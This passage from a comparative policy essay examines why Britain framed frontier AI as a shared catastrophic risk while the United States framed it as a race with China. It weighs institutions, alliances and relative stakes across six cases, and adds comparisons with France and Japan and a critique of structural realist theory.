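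Congress also has bodies that deal only with China. In January 2023 the House of Representatives voted 365 to 65 to create a Select Committee on the Strategic Competition between the United States and the Chinese Communist Party. That July the committee's leaders wrote to four American venture capital firms, demanding details of their investments in Chinese AI and chip companies. Congress had set up the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission in 2000 to report every year on what trade with China means for American security. In April 2023 the commission held a hearing on China's pursuit of defence technologies and the export controls meant to slow it. In November 2024 it recommended a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. The executive branch had its own China specialists in a CIA centre that opened in 2021 and a State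 Department office that opened in December 2022.

None of these bodies could veto a summit, but they employed people to look for anything that might help Beijing and gave them a platform. Parliament had nothing quite like these bodies. Its Intelligence and Security Committee published a severe report on China in July 2023, but the committee covers intelligence in general and can only make recommendations.

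If institutions explain the difference, British policy should follow the prime minister's opinions closely and change quickly. American policy on China should be steadier, and an American safety policy that needs a new law should stall.

In 2023 Sunak changed the taskforce's purpose within weeks, and the Conservatives who objected to his invitation to China could not stop him. Some of the same people had been much more successful in March 2020, when Iain Duncan Smith proposed an amendment to a telecoms bill that would have pushed Huawei out of British networks by the end of 2022. In that vote, 38 Conservative MPs opposed their own government, which won by only 24 votes and needed to pass more telecoms legislation later. In July the government announced a ban on Huawei. In 2023 Sunak brought no bill, so his critics had nothing to amend. They could write letters, as Liz Truss did, or threaten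 to bring down their own prime minister with an election due within fifteen months. Sunak's team thought an agreement without China would be far less meaningful, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), and it did not have to persuade anyone who disagreed.

The American cases fit less well, because the executive branch acted quickly whenever it had the legal means. The Commerce Department issued the chip controls of 2022 without a vote in Congress and put some of them into force the same day. Biden signed his executive order on AI on his own authority, and Trump revoked it the same way. In June 2026 the Commerce Department needed only a letter to cut every foreigner off from two of Anthropic's models. Presidents can also invite whom they like, as Trump showed when Xi Jinping came to Washington that September.

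Congress had supplied those means unevenly. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gave the Commerce Department broad powers over what companies sold abroad, but no law gave anyone powers over frontier models at home, and Biden had to stretch a Korean War statute even to require reports from developers. Members of Congress proposed 181 AI bills in 2023, up from 88 in 2022, according to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024), an annual survey by Stanford University's AI institute. They passed no general law on frontier AI. American officials therefore had clearer legal powers to act on worries about China than on worries about AI itself.

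Britain after the 2024 election is the hardest case for the institutional explanation. Keir Starmer won a majority of more than 170 seats that July after promising binding rules for frontier developers. Nobody in Parliament could have stopped him, but he did not introduce a bill. The British system has few vetoes, which lets a prime minister act but doesn't explain whether he will want to.

### Similar advice in both capitals

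Reporting from 2023 found many advisers with links to effective altruism in both London and Washington. The movement began in Oxford and tries to work out, by evidence and calculation, where charity does the most good. Many of its members and donors regard catastrophic risk from AI as one of the most pressing causes. Their presence in both capitals makes it harder to explain the difference by saying that London listened to people who feared extinction and Washington to people who feared China.

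Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in the capital through a non-profit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service. The money came mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Fellows worked at the Departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security and on two congressional committees. The three senators leading on AI legislation for the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, each had a fellow, though the one in Todd Young's office worked mostly on biotechnology.

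Open Philanthropy also gave the RAND Corporation, a large think tank, more than $15 million in the spring of 2023 for work on AI and biosecurity. That April, Jeff Alstott of RAND circulated a plan for licensing advanced AI, which he said about 40 congressional staff had already seen. He testified to a Senate panel in September, and Senator Mitt Romney said testimony like Alstott's had underscored "the fright that exists in my soul". In response to the article, Horizon said it did not pursue particular policies or choose fellows for their views on long-term risk, and RAND said funders did not influence its analysis. Several senators' offices said the senators made their own decisions.

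The article added that researchers connected with the movement "largely dominate" British efforts to regulate advanced AI. The British government disputed that the movement had such influence. But there were links, since the Center for AI Safety, a partner of the taskforce, had received $5.2 million from Open Philanthropy.

Advisers with the same donor and many of the same fears got a testing institute in London, but in Washington they got hearings, licensing proposals that never became law, and a reporting duty that lasted about a year.

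Some members of the Washington network also helped produce the chip controls. Open Philanthropy provided nearly all the money for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), including $55 million before it opened in 2019. According to *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article on the AI policy news site Transformer, a WIRED investigation traced the controls largely to people who had overlapped at CSET and the White House science office. One was Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, who had earlier researched existential risk at Oxford. Someone who believes AGI could be catastrophic in the wrong hands can sensibly want to keep chips from China, and Washington had a department with the power to do that.

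This supports the institutional explanation, with two reservations. The advice was similar but not identical, because CSET specialised in security and Chinese technology, and Washington already had more demand for that expertise. Funding also doesn't show what a researcher concluded or why, and CSET said it had complete discretion over its research.

Advice also needs an event that prompts governments to act on it. Stephen Hawking warned in 2014 that AI might end the human race, and Nick Bostrom published a book on the subject in Oxford the same year. Boris Johnson asked at the United Nations in 2019 whether AI would bring "pink-eyed terminators", but Ritchie and colleagues point out that his speech did not immediately lead to any policy. British ministers faced few institutional obstacles throughout those years, but did little about catastrophic risk until ChatGPT appeared.

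### Companies and the race with China

American technology companies were telling Congress about a race with China well before 2023. Mark Zuckerberg warned senators in 2018 that restricting American companies in areas like facial recognition would let Chinese ones get ahead. Transformer cites a New Yorker report that Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI needed billions from the government to keep up. One official later concluded it was a sales pitch.

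Some companies both sold to the armed forces and lobbied for larger military AI budgets. Scale AI, which prepares data for training models, got a $249 million deal with the Defense Department in 2022, and the data company Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion. According to the AI Now Institute, a New York research group critical of the industry, campaigners used the race argument against a federal privacy law, a package of antitrust bills in 2022 and an AI accountability bill. In March 2023 technology executives and members of Congress held the first Hill & Valley Forum, an annual meeting to counter Chinese influence on the American technology industry. Its founders included Jacob Helberg, who later advised Palantir's chief executive.

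The companies found a willing audience. "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done," Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer.

It is less clear that companies brought about the chip controls. The controls closed a large market to Nvidia, which the AI Now Institute describes as deeply unhappy about them. Trade associations for firms such as Amazon and Microsoft opposed tighter controls, while Anthropic asked for them. Much of the best evidence of lobbying also comes too late to explain the 2022 controls. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that used China as an argument against a Californian safety bill in 2024, and OpenAI's proposals for Trump's AI plan, which mention China more than thirty times, date from 2025. Companies probably did more to keep Congress from passing safety laws than to start the rivalry with China. Transformer's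 article declares an interest, as the site's main funder is Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving.

The same companies spoke differently in London. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement about existential threats in May 2023 and, according to Ritchie and colleagues, told Sunak that Britain could lead an international summit. Altman also gave warnings in Washington, where he urged Congress to license advanced AI. The companies therefore had several messages rather than one for each capital, and each government took up the one it could use. Britain could host a summit, but it had no frontier developer of its own to compete in a race.

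### What the alliance explains

The leading partner in an alliance can make rules that bind the others, as Washington did in 2022 when it required licences for some chips that foreign manufacturers made with American technology. A junior partner cannot do this, so it has more to gain from bringing countries together. Organising a summit requires neither a large market nor control of the leading companies. But the host needs powerful countries to attend, and in this case the United States also controlled most of the technology.

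On this account Britain should differ from Washington only where Washington doesn't mind, and should fall into line when it does.

London's record after 2023 is the best evidence that the alliance mattered. It declined to sign the Paris statement alongside Washington, postponed its AI bill as Trump turned against regulation, and settled its quarrel over access to models in private. The Huawei ban of 2020 followed the same pattern. American sanctions in May cut the company off from chips made with American technology, and ministers gave this as their reason when they announced the ban in July. But the comparison with 2023 is complicated, because Johnson faced both a Commons rebellion and American pressure in 2020, whereas Sunak faced neither a vote nor any documented American objection in 2023. Either difference could explain why the critics won in 2020 and lost in 2023.

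Washington's power over British access to AI models was clearest in the summer of 2026. Coleman and Lawrence argue in *The new AI taskforce should have one mission* that the June directive has led to a "de facto licensing regime", in which foreigners can use the most capable models only if Washington agrees. They wanted Burnham's new taskforce to increase British bargaining power. Britain could, for example, offer American companies sites and electricity for data centres in return for guaranteed access. The companies may be hard to persuade, because a Carnegie Endowment estimate cited by Coleman and Lawrence finds that a 100-megawatt data centre is worth 19% less in Britain than in America, mostly because it waits ten months longer for a grid connection.

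They also proposed technology for checking whether countries comply with an agreement to slow AI down. If Washington and Beijing ever wanted such an agreement, each would need proof that the other was not training models in secret, and Britain would be hard to exclude if it supplied that proof. Both writers are advocates, one of them a former Treasury adviser, and they may overrate how much others need British expertise. Still, they show why a dependent ally might promote cooperation between rivals, since a role in checking an agreement would give it some influence that its own AI industry does not.

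The alliance explains much less about 2023. Britain's relationship with America did not require ministers to start worrying about loss of control. If the alliance had decided the summit's guest list, China would probably not have been invited. Japan was just as close an ally and reportedly opposed the invitation. The alliance does not explain Washington's own policy either, since the leader of an alliance could use its position to organise joint safety work or to contain a rival. In November 2026, when Burnham knew how easily Washington could cut Britain off, he still told MPs that AI might escape human control, a danger that Trump had called a hoax.

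### What each country could lose

A country that might win a race gives up a possible victory by agreeing to slow down, but a country that cannot win gives up very little. A simple sum makes the argument more exact. Let *p* be a country's chance of winning, *V* the value of winning, *d* the chance that an unrestrained race ends in disaster, and *L* the loss from that disaster. If an agreement to slow down removed both the prize and the danger, a country would gain from it when:

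*d* × *L* > *p* × *V*

Suppose a country gains 100 from victory and loses 1,000 in a disaster. If it has an even chance of winning, its expected gain is 0.5 × 100 = 50, which is 5% of 1,000, so it should want restraint only if the chance of disaster is above 5%. A country with a 1% chance of winning should want restraint if the chance of disaster is above just 0.1%. The two governments could therefore fully accept the same scientific report and still reasonably disagree about what to do.

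The calculation so far leaves out Washington's main fear, a Chinese victory. If *q* is the chance of that and *R* is the harm it would do to America, an agreement that actually bound both countries would benefit Washington when *d* × *L* + *q* × *R* > *p* × *V*, because it would remove this danger too. Fear of China would then be a reason to sign. But if America slowed down and China did not, *q* would rise, and restraint would become more dangerous the more Washington feared losing. Rivalry is therefore an argument against restraint mainly when neither side can check what the other is doing.

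The available figures put the three countries in very different positions:

| | United States | China | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notable AI models, 2023 | 61 | 15 | 4 |
| Notable AI models, 2025 | 50 | 30 | 1 |
| Foundation models, 2023 | 109 | 20 | 8 |
| Private investment in AI, 2025 | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion | $5.9 billion |
| Performance of AI supercomputers, March 2025 | about 75% | about 15% | part of the remaining 10% |

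The 2023 figures come from Stanford HAI, and the supercomputer shares from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). The figures for 2025 models and investment come from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The research organisation Epoch AI selects "notable" models for their performance, historical importance or influence, so the counts don't cover every model. Epoch also keeps adding older models to its list, which makes comparisons between years approximate. A model counts for a country if one of its authors works at an institution there.

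These counts understate Britain's strength in research but are about right on ownership. Google DeepMind does much of its work in London, but the 2026 report counts its models under Google when it ranks organisations. The leading three in 2025 were OpenAI with 19 models, Google with 12 and the Chinese company Alibaba with 11. Britain did better on a broader measure. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (2024) combines 42 indicators into a ranking for 2023 and puts Britain third, behind the United States and China. The United States was well ahead of both, so Britain was poorly placed to compete for first.

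Stanford HAI reported that AI companies in the United States attracted $67.2 billion of private investment in 2023, nearly 8.7 times the Chinese total. By 2025 they were attracting 23 times as much as companies in China and 48 times as much as those in Britain. The comparison with China is misleading because it leaves out state money. Stanford HAI cites an estimate that Chinese government funds put about $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023.

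The chips were at least as concentrated. Nvidia's products made up over 60% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactured almost every leading AI chip. Epoch AI calculated that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the capacity, up from 63% at the start of 2024. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, found that American and Chinese companies ran more than 90% of the data centres that other organisations used for AI. Britain had 523 data centres of all kinds in 2025, more than China's 449, but this count ignores their size.

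More recent estimates show the same order. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts China's share of AI computing at about 11%, measured by electrical power, and projects about 5% for Europe as a whole in 2031. A chart by the writer Dror Poleg, updated in August 2026, shows that the United States and China account for nearly all the computation behind the frontier models in Epoch's database.

China had looked much closer when Washington wrote its first chip controls. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* puts China's share of performance at about 40% at the start of 2022, up from 20% in 2019. Its researchers are unsure whether the rise was real, because they had data on few machines. But officials in Washington also had uncertain information, and a rival that seems to have doubled its share in three years is an obvious reason to worry about relative gains.

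### How large is the prize?

The result depends on *V*, which can't be worked out from data on data centres. Transformer reports that, after ChatGPT appeared, it became popular among American officials to think that AGI was close, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever got there first would stay dominant. If all this is true, the prize is enormous and coming second would be a catastrophe. If AI is more like electricity, many countries can benefit from it and being first matters much less.

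Chinese planners mostly wrote about AI as a general-purpose technology. The country's economic planning agency compared it to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, and the AI+ Initiative, the main Chinese plan for using AI, does not mention AGI. Washington's idea of what was at stake therefore evidently came partly from its own debates, although published plans may omit military ambitions and the heads of several Chinese companies say they want to build AGI.

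America's position had hardly changed since Biden's last year, yet two of Trump's AI advisers drew nearly the opposite conclusion about exports. Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI a distraction. David Sacks, who was in charge of AI policy at the White House for a time, thought that America would win if the world ran on American technology, and that it was better for Chinese AI to use American chips than for China to make its own. Both administrations still wanted to beat China, so a country's position can explain that goal better than it explains the policies chosen to reach it.

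### Britain's wish to be an "AI superpower"

The British government still talked as if it hoped to win in AI, and so appeared to believe it had plenty to lose. Its National AI Strategy of 2021 was a ten-year plan to make the country "a global AI superpower". Michelle Donelan used the phrase "AI superpower" again in the white paper of March 2023, and a month later ministers announced the taskforce as a step towards becoming a science and technology superpower by 2030. In April 2026 the government launched a £500 million fund to invest in British AI companies.

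Britain's actions suggest a more modest view. Ritchie and colleagues write that it "had no illusions about matching the US or China" in building models. Ministers mostly seem to have used "superpower" to mean a country where companies start up, invest and use AI. Voluntary tests of a few American-owned models did not threaten that, but regulation might have. Sunak refused to hurry to regulate, Donelan warned of stifling innovation, and Starmer let his bill be delayed. As the stakes explanation should lead us to expect, the government promoted restraint that would mostly burden others while avoiding rules that might hurt British growth.

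There is also direct evidence that British politicians saw hosting a summit as a response to the country's relative weakness in AI. In 2018, five years before the Bletchley summit, a House of Lords committee heard how little Britain invested in AI compared with the United States and China. It concluded that the country had to choose "a realistic role" or become a passive observer, and proposed that it host a global summit in London by the end of 2019. The committee wanted the summit to discuss the ethical use of AI, and it thought the real risks were "far more mundane" than superintelligence. Britain's position gave the peers a reason to propose a summit, but it did not determine which risks concerned them.

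This explanation does not easily account for changes over time. Britain had as little chance of winning in April 2023, when the taskforce was about growth, as in June, when it was about safety. By 2025 its position had weakened, which should have made it keener on restraint, but Starmer's government was less keen than Sunak's had been.

### The six cases compared

| Case | Institutions | Alliances | Stakes |
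|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023 | Fits: ministers changed its purpose in weeks without a vote | Explains little | Partly fits: testing cost Britain little, but its position had not changed |
| Invitation to China and Bletchley summit, 2023 | Fits: critics had no vote to win | Partly fits: hosting gave Britain standing, but an ally objected to the guest | Fits: Britain gave up no lead |
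| American chip controls, 2022–23 | Partly fits: Congress had provided the powers, but the executive acted alone | Partly fits: explains how Washington could bind allied manufacturers, not why it wanted to | Fits: the leader tried to keep its lead |
| Biden's executive order and delegation, 2023 | Partly fits: no frontier law followed, and the next president revoked the order | Partly fits: Washington wanted to lead on safety too | Partly fits: a leader burdened its own companies, but only with reports |
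| Britain's move towards Washington, 2024–26 | Doesn't fit: a huge majority produced no law | Fits: London depended on American consent | Doesn't fit: Britain had less to lose than before |
| Manchester Compact and US–China dialogue, 2026 | Partly fits: both leaders acted without a vote, but bodies devoted to China did not prevent the dialogue | Partly fits: Britain sought a role as broker while contradicting Trump | Fits: London asked for restraint, and Washington gave up no advantage |

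The entries are judgements, so counting them would suggest more precision than they have. Some cases also matter more than others, above all the chip controls, which cost American companies sales.

I would be wrong to treat the three as equals, though, and stakes come first.

Stakes explain the direction of the biggest choices in both capitals. Washington accepted real losses to protect its lead in AI, while London, which had no lead to protect, proposed restraint that required it to give up little. The Lords committee was already reasoning from Britain's stakes in 2018, before Sunak became prime minister and ChatGPT was released. Stakes do not explain when London changed its mind or why it settled on catastrophic risk. Explaining those requires looking at the advisers, the company heads and the shock of a new product.

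Institutions come second, fairly close behind stakes. They explain how a few people with a new worry could redirect a British taskforce in weeks and bring China to Bletchley despite their own party's objections. They also explain why similar advice in Washington had the most effect where Congress had already granted the necessary powers. They rank below stakes because a British prime minister faces few vetoes and can act in either direction, as when Sunak put safety on the agenda and Starmer put off a law.

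Of the three factors, alliances explain the least of the difference in 2023, when Washington let London go its own way and London mostly did. They would explain the most in 2025 and 2026. By then, British testers needed American consent to see the models they were supposed to examine, and neither a large majority in Parliament nor a small stake in the AI race could secure it.

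## What the comparison shows about structural explanations

The six cases suggest that stakes mattered most. A structural explanation therefore looks promising, because what a country can lose in AI depends largely on its position relative to other countries. But that finding is based on only two countries. France was in about the same position as Britain in 2023, yet its government treated AI mainly as an industry it might miss out on.

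### Why a leading power would put its rival first

Kenneth Waltz's argument begins with the lack of any authority above states. Nobody enforces their promises to one another or has to rescue them, so each must provide for its own safety and watch what others could do to it. A state may refuse an agreement that would benefit both sides because the other would gain more and could turn the difference into weapons. This worry grows when the rival is close behind and the gain has military uses, and officials in Washington believed both were true of frontier AI.

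Waltz argued in *Structural Realism after the Cold War* that nuclear weapons changed how states seek security but did not give them a common authority. His followers would expect the same of AI.

Joseph Grieco, another American political scientist, put the worry into a formula in 1988. With the letters changed, a state values an agreement at:

*g* − *k* × (*r* − *g*)

Here *g* is a state's own gain, *r* is the other side's gain, and *k* measures how much the state minds a gap between them. Suppose an agreement to share methods of testing dangerous models would gain the United States 10 and China, which has more to learn, 14. If Washington doesn't mind the gap, *k* is 0 and the agreement is worth 10. If *k* is 3, the agreement is worth 10 − 3 × 4 = −2, and Washington refuses it even though it would have made the United States safer. Britain might face the same gains, but it isn't competing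 with China for first place, so its *k* is small and it signs.

Waltz would have objected to this use of his theory. He meant it to explain recurring outcomes, such as states balancing against a dominant power, and not why one government adopted one policy. Mearsheimer (2009), in *Reckless States and Realism*, traces this limit to Waltz's decision not to assume that states act rationally. He thinks that decision undermines the rest of the theory too, because great powers' actions heavily influence the outcomes, and a theory that can't predict the actions is unlikely to predict the outcomes reliably. Any prediction about London and Washington therefore needs the assumption Waltz left out, that governments judge their position roughly correctly and act on it. If the prediction fails, that assumption may be at fault.

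Nathan Sears, a Canadian scholar of international relations, applied similar reasoning to dangers that threaten everyone. *Nathan A Sears 1987 2023*, a memorial post on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarizes his dissertation on why states repeatedly fail to take extraordinary action for humanity's survival. He argued that nobody has the authority to act for humanity, so the great powers decide between them whether anyone does. In his account, people inside each great power who want to protect humanity compete with people who want to protect the nation. When the second group prevails, fear of the rival outweighs fear of the common danger. Sears studied the attempt to control atomic energy between 1942 and 1946, the negotiation of the Biological Weapons Convention between 1968 and 1972, and AI since 2014.

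He also proposed a new test for a great power, which the obituary *Nathan Sears* sums up as "who can destroy the world?" He applied it to eight countries, looking at nuclear war, climate change and AI. The United States, China and Russia passed, but Britain, France and Japan did not.

Together, these arguments predict that a leading power with a close rival will prioritize relative gains. A secondary power has no lead to lose and can rely on its ally for protection, so it is free to speak for everyone. Sears died on 16 March 2023, months before the Bletchley summit, so he cannot have fitted his theory to what the two governments did there.

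Sears's theory, however, is only partly structural. Besides the distribution of power, it includes the influence of domestic groups and the beliefs of political leaders. Evidence that Sunak's opinions mattered in 2023 would therefore fit his theory, but it would count against explanations that rely on a country's position alone.

### What two similar countries can show

John Stuart Mill described the logic of comparing similar cases in 1843. If two cases have different outcomes but are otherwise alike in every respect but one, that one difference is the cause or part of it. Researchers never find countries that alike, but a close match still lets them discard some explanations.

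Britain and the United States share a language and an intelligence alliance, dealt with the same AI companies, and heard many of the same expert warnings. These similarities cannot by themselves explain why the governments differed.

The comparison cannot separate the three remaining factors, because Britain and the United States differ in institutions, alliance role and stakes all at once. Any one factor, any pair or all three together could have produced the difference in framing, which leaves seven explanations that fit equally well. A leading AI power with a British-style parliament would help to separate the factors, but no such country exists.

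The argument for putting stakes first therefore depends on evidence from inside each case, such as the lost chip sales that Washington accepted and the House of Lords committee that proposed a summit because Britain was weak. That evidence can show what officials had in mind, but not what they would have done in a country with a different rank.

### One country at two dates

Comparing a country with its own recent past keeps much more constant than comparing two countries does. Between March and June 2023, Britain had the same prime minister, Parliament, allies and rank in AI, yet its new taskforce went from promoting growth to studying catastrophic risk. The factors that stayed the same cannot explain why the change came when it did, though they may have made it possible.

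A defender of the structural account could answer that the government had been weak all along, and that ministers had only just understood this and begun to act accordingly. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March, and £100 million was plainly not going to buy Britain a competitor. That may well be why the government stopped using the word "sovereign" in its press releases. But a government that has given up on winning could turn to many other issues, such as jobs, copyright or cheap access to American models, and its rank gives it no particular reason to focus on the risk of losing control of AI.

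Washington's rank hardly changed on the day of Trump's inauguration either, when he revoked Biden's safety order and left the chip controls alone. He later loosened the controls, saying in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell its H200, a chip well above the 2023 thresholds, to approved customers in China.

American agencies framed AI differently from one another even at the same time. Besides texts that follow threat logic or risk logic, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells found two that contain neither, including a 2024 State Department statement that mentions no adversary or future hazard. They think a body's mandate shapes its language, and they cite earlier studies that found institutions similarly influence how governments talk about floods and climate change. The agencies all served the same state, so its position in the world can't explain why they differed.

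### France and Japan

France is the country closest to Britain in rank. The two have similar populations and economies, and both have nuclear weapons and permanent seats on the United Nations Security Council. If rank determined how a government framed advanced AI, France should have framed it much as Britain did.

France signed the Bletchley Declaration at the start of November 2023, but later that month it joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding European Union rules for foundation models, and proposed codes of conduct instead. In March 2024 a commission advised President Emmanuel Macron to spend about €5 billion a year for five years so that France would not fall behind. When Macron hosted the Paris summit in February 2025, he announced €109 billion of investment in AI. France also founded an institute to evaluate AI, but not until January 2025, more than a year after Britain did.

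The obvious explanation is Mistral AI, a French company founded in April 2023 that hoped to compete with OpenAI. Its founders had reason to fear strict rules, and the French government had an interest in listening to them. Stanford HAI counted eight notable models from France in 2023 and four from Britain. This supports the argument about stakes but offers little support for Waltz. By structure he meant the distribution of power among states, which a start-up a few months old had not changed. The case is also an imperfect test, because European institutions were already writing a law and France had to take a position on it, while Britain had left the EU and could stay vague.

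Japan is harder to reconcile with the idea that a secondary power speaks for everyone. On 31 March 2023 the Japanese government announced that exporters would need licences for 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment, and the rules took effect on 23 July. They followed an understanding with Washington and the Netherlands. Tokyo did not name China, but left it off a list of 42 destinations with easier procedures. Japan thus joined the rivalry between the United States and China at a cost to its own manufacturers, which sold a great deal of equipment in China.

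On 30 October 2023 the G7, under Japan's presidency, published a code of conduct for developers of advanced models. The code mentions biological weapons and models that copy themselves. Japan had therefore recognised many of the dangers that worried Sunak, but it worked on them with rich democracies and reportedly resisted inviting China to Bletchley.

Geography helps explain Japan's behaviour. Japan is close to China and relies on American forces for its defence, whereas Britain is far away. A structural theory can allow for this by predicting that a secondary power speaks for everyone only when the rival is distant. That prediction fits Japan but not France, which is as far from China as Britain is.

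### The study of American, European and Chinese texts

In *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, Ruiyi Guo and Bodong Zhang argue instead that governments use the same words about AI but fit them into their own established ways of governing. Rivalry alone therefore cannot explain why their rules differ.

They collected official texts from 2023 to 2025, among them the European Union's AI Act, Biden's executive order and China's Global AI Governance Initiative. A program moved a window 15 words wide along each text and recorded which words appeared in it together. It then scored each pair:

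score = log [ *p*(*x*, *y*) ÷ ( *p*(*x*) × *p*(*y*) ) ] ÷ −log *p*(*x*, *y*)

Here *p*(*x*) is the share of windows that contain word *x*, and *p*(*x*, *y*) is the share that contain both words. The score is 0 if two words appear together as often as expected by chance, and 1 if they always appear together.

The word closest to "safety" in the European texts was "health", with a score of 0.517. In the American texts it was "robustness" (0.383), followed by "reliability" (0.342). In the Chinese texts, where *anquan* means both safety and security, the closest word was "stability" (0.242). Guo and Zhang conclude that Brussels governs AI as a product to certify, Washington as a system to improve, and Beijing as infrastructure to keep stable. They add that if the three are not governing the same thing, they cannot be competing over a single asset.

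The European result has a solid basis, because "health" appears in 975 windows. But "robustness" and "reliability" each appear in only 15 windows of the American texts. A single mention produces exactly that count when a 15-word window advances one word at a time. The conclusion that Americans treat safety as an engineering property may therefore depend partly on one use of each word.

The argument against rivalry also goes too far. Two governments can mean different things by "safety" and still compete for the same chips. The American export rules use a chip's operations per second, a measure that does not depend on what Washington or Beijing means by "safety."

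The study includes no British texts, so it can't settle anything about Britain. Guo and Zhang deliberately studied only the "AI superpowers" and acknowledge that they may have missed how middle powers govern AI. They also warn that official texts may not match what officials do. They treat 2023 to 2025 as one period, so they could not have detected a change between March and June of one year.

If one extends their idea to Britain anyway, Britain probably belongs beside the United States. The white paper of March 2023 left AI to existing regulators, each in its own field, which is close to what they describe in Washington. The idea therefore fits British policy in March but fits the taskforce in June poorly. Habits of governing, like a country's rank, change slowly, so they can't easily explain a shift within three months.

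### How a defender of structure could reply

One reply is that position limits what states do more than what they say. Waltz's theory is not about speeches, and Sunak could talk about humanity because nobody asked him to give anything up for it. One of the cases Sears studied is a good precedent. In June 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed that an international authority control atomic energy everywhere. Its delegate, Bernard Baruch, spoke of a choice between world peace and world destruction. But Washington meant to keep its bombs until the controls were working, while Moscow wanted them destroyed first. The plan failed, and the United States kept its lead.

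The reply is fair, but it limits the structural explanation considerably. If position leaves governments free to say what they like, it does not explain how they frame a danger, and that framing is what differed between London and Washington in 2023. Framing also had some practical effects, since it decided what British testers looked for and who was invited to Bletchley.

Japan and South Korea weaken the argument that Britain's dependence on the United States explains why London refused to sign the Paris statement and delayed its AI law in 2025. Both countries host American troops and have North Korea nearby, so they have at least as much reason as Britain to please Washington, yet both signed the statement. South Korea's parliament had also passed a general AI law in December 2024, which includes safety duties for developers of very large models and took effect in January 2026.

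Britain may have depended on the United States in a more relevant way, since AISI needed early access to American models. That answer is reasonable, and the events of 2026 strengthen it. But it means that being a junior ally was not enough to produce Britain's behaviour. Explaining that behaviour also requires knowing what Britain needed at the time and how its ministers expected Washington to react.

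A defender of structural explanations can also argue that structure takes time to change policy. Waltz thought competition affects states gradually, because those that ignore their position suffer and others learn from them. On that view, Sunak's summit was a brief departure, and Starmer's government brought British policy back into line with the country's position. Burnham's speeches in November 2026 are hard to explain on this argument. Washington had cut off British access to models twice in six months, which had just given ministers a clear lesson about their position, yet the prime minister responded by proposing a compact for the whole G20.

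### Three claims about position

People who say that a country's position explains its AI policy may be making any of three claims:

- Position determines framing, so that governments in the same position will describe the danger in the same way.
- Position makes some framings cheaper. A government can choose either one, but at a different price.
- Position decides which framings last. Governments may say what they like for a while, but framings that don't suit their position fade.

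The cases are strong evidence against the claim that a country's position determines how it frames advanced AI. Britain changed its framing while its rank stayed the same, American agencies disagreed with one another, and France chose a different framing from Britain's.

The claim about how much a government would have to give up is much better supported, and the best evidence comes from Washington. American officials accepted the shared-threat framing when they had to give up little, as at Bletchley in 2023 and in the incident channel agreed with Beijing in 2026. They rejected the argument Chinese officials made about the chip controls in Geneva, when accepting it would have meant giving up part of the American lead. The government and its position were the same or nearly so in these cases, while what it had to give up varied, so this evidence avoids the problem of comparing only two countries.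 London's choices also fit, since the taskforce and the summit cost it some money and caused a quarrel in the governing party.

This argument can become circular, because after a government has made any choice, one can say it had little to lose. An observer can estimate lost sales, a lost lead and an ally's anger beforehand, and anyone using the argument should do so. The argument also predicts only what governments are more likely to do. Japan accepted lost sales to restrict exports of its equipment, and France had as little to lose as Britain by leading a campaign about catastrophic risk but didn't want to.

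The claim about what lasts is harder to judge, partly because four years is a short time to test it. In Washington, as the claim predicts, the goal of staying ahead of China survived a change of party, while the duty to report on dangerous models was gone within about a year. In London, the shared-threat framing faded in 2025 and returned in 2026, which the claim doesn't predict.

The history of the Biological Weapons Convention covers a longer period, and Britain played a large part in it. In August 1968 British diplomats proposed a separate ban on biological weapons, and the following July they presented a draft treaty. The proposal made little progress until President Nixon renounced the weapons in November 1969, partly because his advisers thought such weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal. Moscow accepted a separate treaty in 1971, and countries began signing it in April 1972. Britain,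 a secondary power, had claimed to speak for all countries, and its idea survived because the United States, the leading power, had little to lose by accepting it.

The treaty is still in force, but it has no inspectors, and the Soviet government secretly enlarged its biological weapons programme after signing it. Agreement between the great powers preserved the shared-threat framing for more than half a century but did not make the Soviet government act on it.
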